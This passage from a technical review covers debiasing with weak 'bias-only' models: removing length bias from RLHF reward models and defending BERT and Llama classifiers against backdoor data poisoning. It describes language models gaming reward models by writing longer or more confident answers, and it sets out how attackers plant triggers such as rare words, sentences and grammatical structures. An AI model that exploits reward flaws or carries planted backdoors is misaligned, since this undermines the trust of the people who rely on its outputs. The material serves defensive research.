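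It is also hard to tell what a weak model has removed. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models on MNLI and checked them against two known biases. One failed to learn anything. The others labelled 72% to 77% of pairs correctly where a simple hypothesis-only model was right, and 48% to 50% where it was wrong. The gap shows that they had learned hypothesis-only cues. But 48% is well above chance, so they had learned something else too, and we cannot tell from this test whether that was another bias or part of the task. Running *UNMASK*'s edits on the weak model before debiasing would give a partial answer by showing which patterns the weak model uses, and so which ones the main model will be trained to discount.

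## Removing length bias from reward models and defending against poisoned data

Researchers have also used weak bias-only models in training language models, both to counter reward models' preference for long answers and to defend against training data that an attacker has tampered with.

### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a network that scores answers to prompts. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. People tend to prefer longer answers, partly because these often contain more detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of its test pairs. Length is much easier to detect than quality, so the reward model learns to reward length itself, and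 the language model then raises its score by writing more.

Residual fitting carries over because choosing between two answers is a classification with two labels. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, standard training sets the probability that people prefer the first to σ(r₁ − r₂). Adding a bias-only model's scores b₁ and b₂ gives

σ[(r₁ − r₂) + (b₁ − b₂)]

which is a product of experts. Suppose the bias-only model knows only which answer is longer and gives that answer 58%. For a pair that the main model scores equally, the gradient on the preferred answer's score is −0.50 in standard training. In residual fitting it is −0.42 if people preferred the longer answer and −0.58 if they preferred the shorter one. The correction is mild because this feature alone predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance.

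### A large and a small reward model in a product

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, paired a 7-billion-parameter main reward model with a 560-million-parameter bias-only model. The small model receives the same prompt and answer, but with random noise added to each token's vector. The noise blurs the meaning but leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so length should be one of the few things the small model can still learn. The small model also has a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. After training, only the main model is used to compute rewards.

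The published formula adds the logarithms of the two rewards, which can't be literally right because several of the reward models give negative scores on average. The researchers probably added the scores themselves. More importantly, both models learn from the loss on the combination. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues avoided this by giving the bias-only model its own loss. Here, only the small model's size, learning rate and noisy input make it more likely than the main model to account for length.

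One test suggests that the bias-only model learned to reward length. The researchers tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the bias-only model's rewards alone. The average answer length grew from 513 to 684 (probably characters, since they capped answers at 512 tokens). A separate reward model scored these answers lower than Alpaca's answers from before tuning.

Alpaca's answers grew to a length of 689 with a standard reward model and 586 with the debiased one. Across three language models and two sets of prompts, debiasing removed between 51% and 70% of the growth in length. The correlation between reward and length fell less, for example from 0.39 to 0.24 with BLOOMZ and from 0.26 to 0.24 with LLaMA.

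Answer quality seems to have held up. Human judges preferred the debiased Alpaca to the one tuned with a standard reward model in 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and GPT-4 preferred it in 59.6%. Shen and colleagues used only a small sample for the human evaluation and report no margin of error. Their method achieved higher reward scores in only 11 of 30 comparisons, although they write that it achieves higher scores. The lower scores are hard to interpret because the reward models that assigned them may themselves favour longer answers.

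### Fitting the relation between length and reward first

Zhao and colleagues give the bias-only part much less to work with. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train a reward model in the standard way, so that it acquires the length bias.
2. Train a network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the reward model's scores. Its only input is the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Continue training the reward model on human preferences, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so the small network can follow any bias that remains.

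This method is related to residual fitting, but it never combines its two parts into a product. The small network learns how the reward model responds to length, whereas a bias-only model would learn how well length predicts people's choices. The penalty is also stricter, because it pushes the correlation between score and length towards zero, while residual fitting allows a correlation that comes from the answers' content. If people's choices in the test pairs were all correct, a perfect judge would score the longer answer higher 58% of the time, so its scores would probably correlate with length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, and that some prompts require them.

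The table shows how often each reward model picks the answer that people preferred.

| | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

Accuracy on the two kinds of pair is now much closer, but total accuracy has hardly changed. As with the entailed and non-entailed pairs in HANS, simply lowering the score of every long answer could produce much of this pattern.

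A better test is how the rewards affect a language model's answers. The next table gives the win rate against the same model before it used the rewards, judged by GPT-4 with a statistical correction for length. In "best of eight", the reward model picks one of eight answers. In the other rows, the language model is trained with DPO or SimPO, which learn from pairs of answers that the reward model has labelled, or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

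| | Win rate, standard | Win rate, FiMi-RM | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, Qwen | 68.3 | 72.6 | 638 → 543 |
| Best of eight, Gemma | 62.9 | 66.7 | 756 → 534 |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.6 | 62.2 | 1,089 → 757 |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.4 | 59.5 | 1,135 → 773 |
| SimPO, Qwen | 53.7 | 55.0 | 711 → 549 |
| GRPO, Qwen | 58.8 | 67.4 | 1,285 → 999 |

Answers became shorter and the win rate rose in every row. After DPO, scores also rose on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. None of these results has a margin of error, and the correction for length is imperfect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite a model whose length-corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed, a six-point difference that is larger than most of the gains in the table.

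The evidence for using a flexible small network is also weaker than the evidence for the penalty. The standard reward model's scores rise almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then level off, so a straight line can't fit the whole curve. But replacing the network with a straight line gave a win rate of 71.7% in the first row of the table, so most of the gain doesn't depend on modelling the curve.

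### Other biases of the reward model

Neither study measured whether the language model developed other biases as its answers became shorter. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in reward models, including these two, and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

They also show that such a shift can happen. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, using four runs per setting:

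| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states in its answers | 80% | 84% |

The model became less accurate and slightly more confident, which a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the last figure on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty removes hedging, but they didn't test directly whether the language model was exploiting that preference. The experiment is a reason to measure confidence and accuracy after any length correction. But it used a fixed penalty, which is cruder than a bias-only model, so it doesn't show that a product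 of experts has the same effect.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter. In a simplified setting, Lamparth and colleagues let the reward be the sum of several features, such as length, confidence and quality, which vary normally in the language model's answers before training. Removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature after training by

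−(covariance of length with that feature) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. If that model's longer answers tend to be better, quality falls, and if they tend to be worse, quality rises. The covariance is a property of the language model, so the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on answers from another source can be identical in both cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

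They also re-tested a published correction that fits reward as a smooth function of length and subtracts the fit, leaving a residual in the original regression sense. Averaged over five reward models, the strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, which compete with each other, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. FiMi-RM also computes its correlation across prompts, although its more even accuracy on pairs suggests it reduced the bias within prompts too.

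Correcting for length bias can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of current reward models, found a significant length-related bias in every model it tested, but the direction varied. An older model scored long answers higher, while efforts to remove that bias from newer models can leave them scoring short wrong answers above correct ones.

Other work from 2026 targets several biases together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons while the reward model is in use to counter five types of bias. Choosing how many neurons to adjust for each type meant searching 16,807 combinations. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first looks for features that raise a reward model's scores without improving the answer. It then rewrites the worse answer in a pair to add such a feature and trains the reward model on the altered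 pair. The altered pairs serve as counterexamples to the bias, whereas residual fitting relies on counterexamples already in the data.

### A shallow model that absorbs the trigger

In a backdoor attack, someone inserts a trigger, such as a rare word, into a small share of the training examples and relabels them with a target label. A model trained on this data predicts the target label when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat the trigger as a bias that a weak model will learn first. Their "trigger-only" model consists of the first few layers of the main network. They train both models together by multiplying their predicted probabilities, with an exponent on those of the trigger-only model.

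The experiments cover four attacks on BERT. The first inserts rare words, the second inserts a fixed sentence, and the third rewrites the text in a particular grammatical structure. The fourth mixes all three. The attacker poisons 5% of the training data in the first two attacks and 20% in the others. The tasks are classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), tweets by whether they are offensive (OffensEval), and news articles by topic (AG News).

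Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on clean test data. The attack success rate is how often the model assigns the target label to test examples that contain a trigger. "Denoised" adds R-Drop, a step to counter wrong labels.

| | Rare words | Sentence | Grammar | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | | | | |
| No defence | 97.8 / 90.9 | 99.8 / 91.3 | 95.8 / 89.7 | 96.8 / 89.6 |
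| Product | 10.0 / 90.6 | 18.2 / 90.8 | 29.1 / 89.5 | 28.4 / 89.7 |
| Denoised product | 6.1 / 91.2 | 12.6 / 91.5 | 23.0 / 88.9 | 12.7 / 89.7 |
| Trained on clean data | 11.2 / 91.2 | 21.9 / 91.2 | 25.2 / 91.2 | 20.6 / 91.2 |
| **OffensEval** | | | | |
| No defence | 99.8 / 83.2 | 100 / 83.4 | 98.6 / 82.3 | 98.9 / 81.0 |
| Product | 12.1 / 81.7 | 15.4 / 82.0 | 10.0 / 84.2 | 6.4 / 81.5 |
| Denoised product | 7.6 / 84.9 | 6.1 / 84.2 | 5.0 / 85.0 | 5.9 / 83.7 |
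| Trained on clean data | 7.1 / 83.5 | 6.1 / 83.5 | 5.3 / 83.5 | 4.9 / 83.5 |
| **AG News** | | | | |
| No defence | 99.9 / 94.5 | 100 / 94.4 | 99.8 / 94.5 | 99.9 / 94.1 |
| Product | 1.0 / 89.8 | 0.4 / 91.8 | 12.7 / 90.3 | 9.7 / 89.8 |
| Denoised product | 0.9 / 94.9 | 0.8 / 92.5 | 11.3 / 92.5 | 10.1 / 90.8 |
| Trained on clean data | 0.7 / 94.5 | 0.7 / 94.5 | 5.2 / 94.5 | 2.1 / 94.5 |

The right baseline is a model trained on clean data, since even that model sometimes predicts the target label by mistake. Compared with this baseline, the defence removes nearly all of the backdoor on OffensEval but leaves part of it on AG News for the grammatical and mixed attacks. ONION, an older defence that deletes suspicious words, reduced the success rate of the rare-word attack on SST-2 to 18.8% but left that of the grammatical attack at 93.3%, because the grammatical attack inserts no unusual words.

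### Handling the wrong labels

The product protects the main model from a wrong label only if the trigger-only model has detected the trigger. Liu and colleagues tried four remedies on top of the product:

- R-Drop runs each example through the network twice, with different random units switched off, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing replaces each label with a slightly less certain one.
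- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a loss term that treats the model's own predictions as the correct answer.
- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the trigger-only model predicts confidently.

None of the four is best in every case. R-Drop improved clean accuracy over the plain product in 11 of the 12 cases in the table, but part of this gain is unrelated to the attack. On unpoisoned OffensEval data, the denoised product scored 85.1%, compared with 83.5% for standard training. Standard training with R-Drop would have been a fairer baseline, but the study doesn't report it.

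The gain in clean accuracy also disappears with a larger model. On Llama-2-7B, the defence lowered attack success from at least 91.9% to at most 19.5%, but clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all eight tests.

Two of those tests had an attack success rate of exactly zero. This may be too low, since a model that ignored the trigger would still sometimes predict the target label by mistake. The main model may have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against that label, much as models trained with methods for VQA-CP learn to avoid the usual training answers. An attacker could then use the trigger to steer predictions away from the target label. Comparing predictions for the same text with and without the trigger would show whether the trigger has this effect.

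### Why a planted trigger is an easier case

Discounting a poisoned example discards a wrong label, whereas discounting an example that fits a natural bias usually wastes a correct one. The trigger is also absent from nearly all clean text, at least when it is a rare word or a fixed sentence. A trigger-only model can therefore come close to the ideal bias-only model from the leak test on SNLI, and training with it then amounts to deleting the poisoned examples. Here that removes at most 20% of the data, much less than at the high leak rates in that test.

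Natural biases offer neither advantage. Negation, for example, occurs in a large share of correctly labelled examples and often matters to their meaning. The grammatical trigger is closer to a natural bias because ordinary writers use the same structure, and it was the hardest of the three single triggers to remove on SST-2 and AG News.

Planted triggers also make it easier to choose settings without clean data. After training, Liu and colleagues collect the training examples whose given label gets a very high probability from the trigger-only model and a low one from the main model. They treat these as probably poisoned, and the opposite cases as probably clean. With a good setting, the main model predicts the given labels in the second group but not in the first. With a natural bias, many labels in the first group would be correct, so this would be a poor way to choose settings. Even with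 triggers, the check works only if the trigger-only model has learned the backdoor.

The advantage ends if the trigger is no easier to learn than the task. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a trigger that the first few layers miss, and Liu and colleagues didn't test such an attack. They also tested only attacks that change labels. If an attacker adds triggers only to examples that already have the target label, discounting those examples again loses correct information. The defence works only during training, so it can't repair a finished model. The experiments cover only classification, and the researchers say that extending the defence to models that generate text would take substantial further work.
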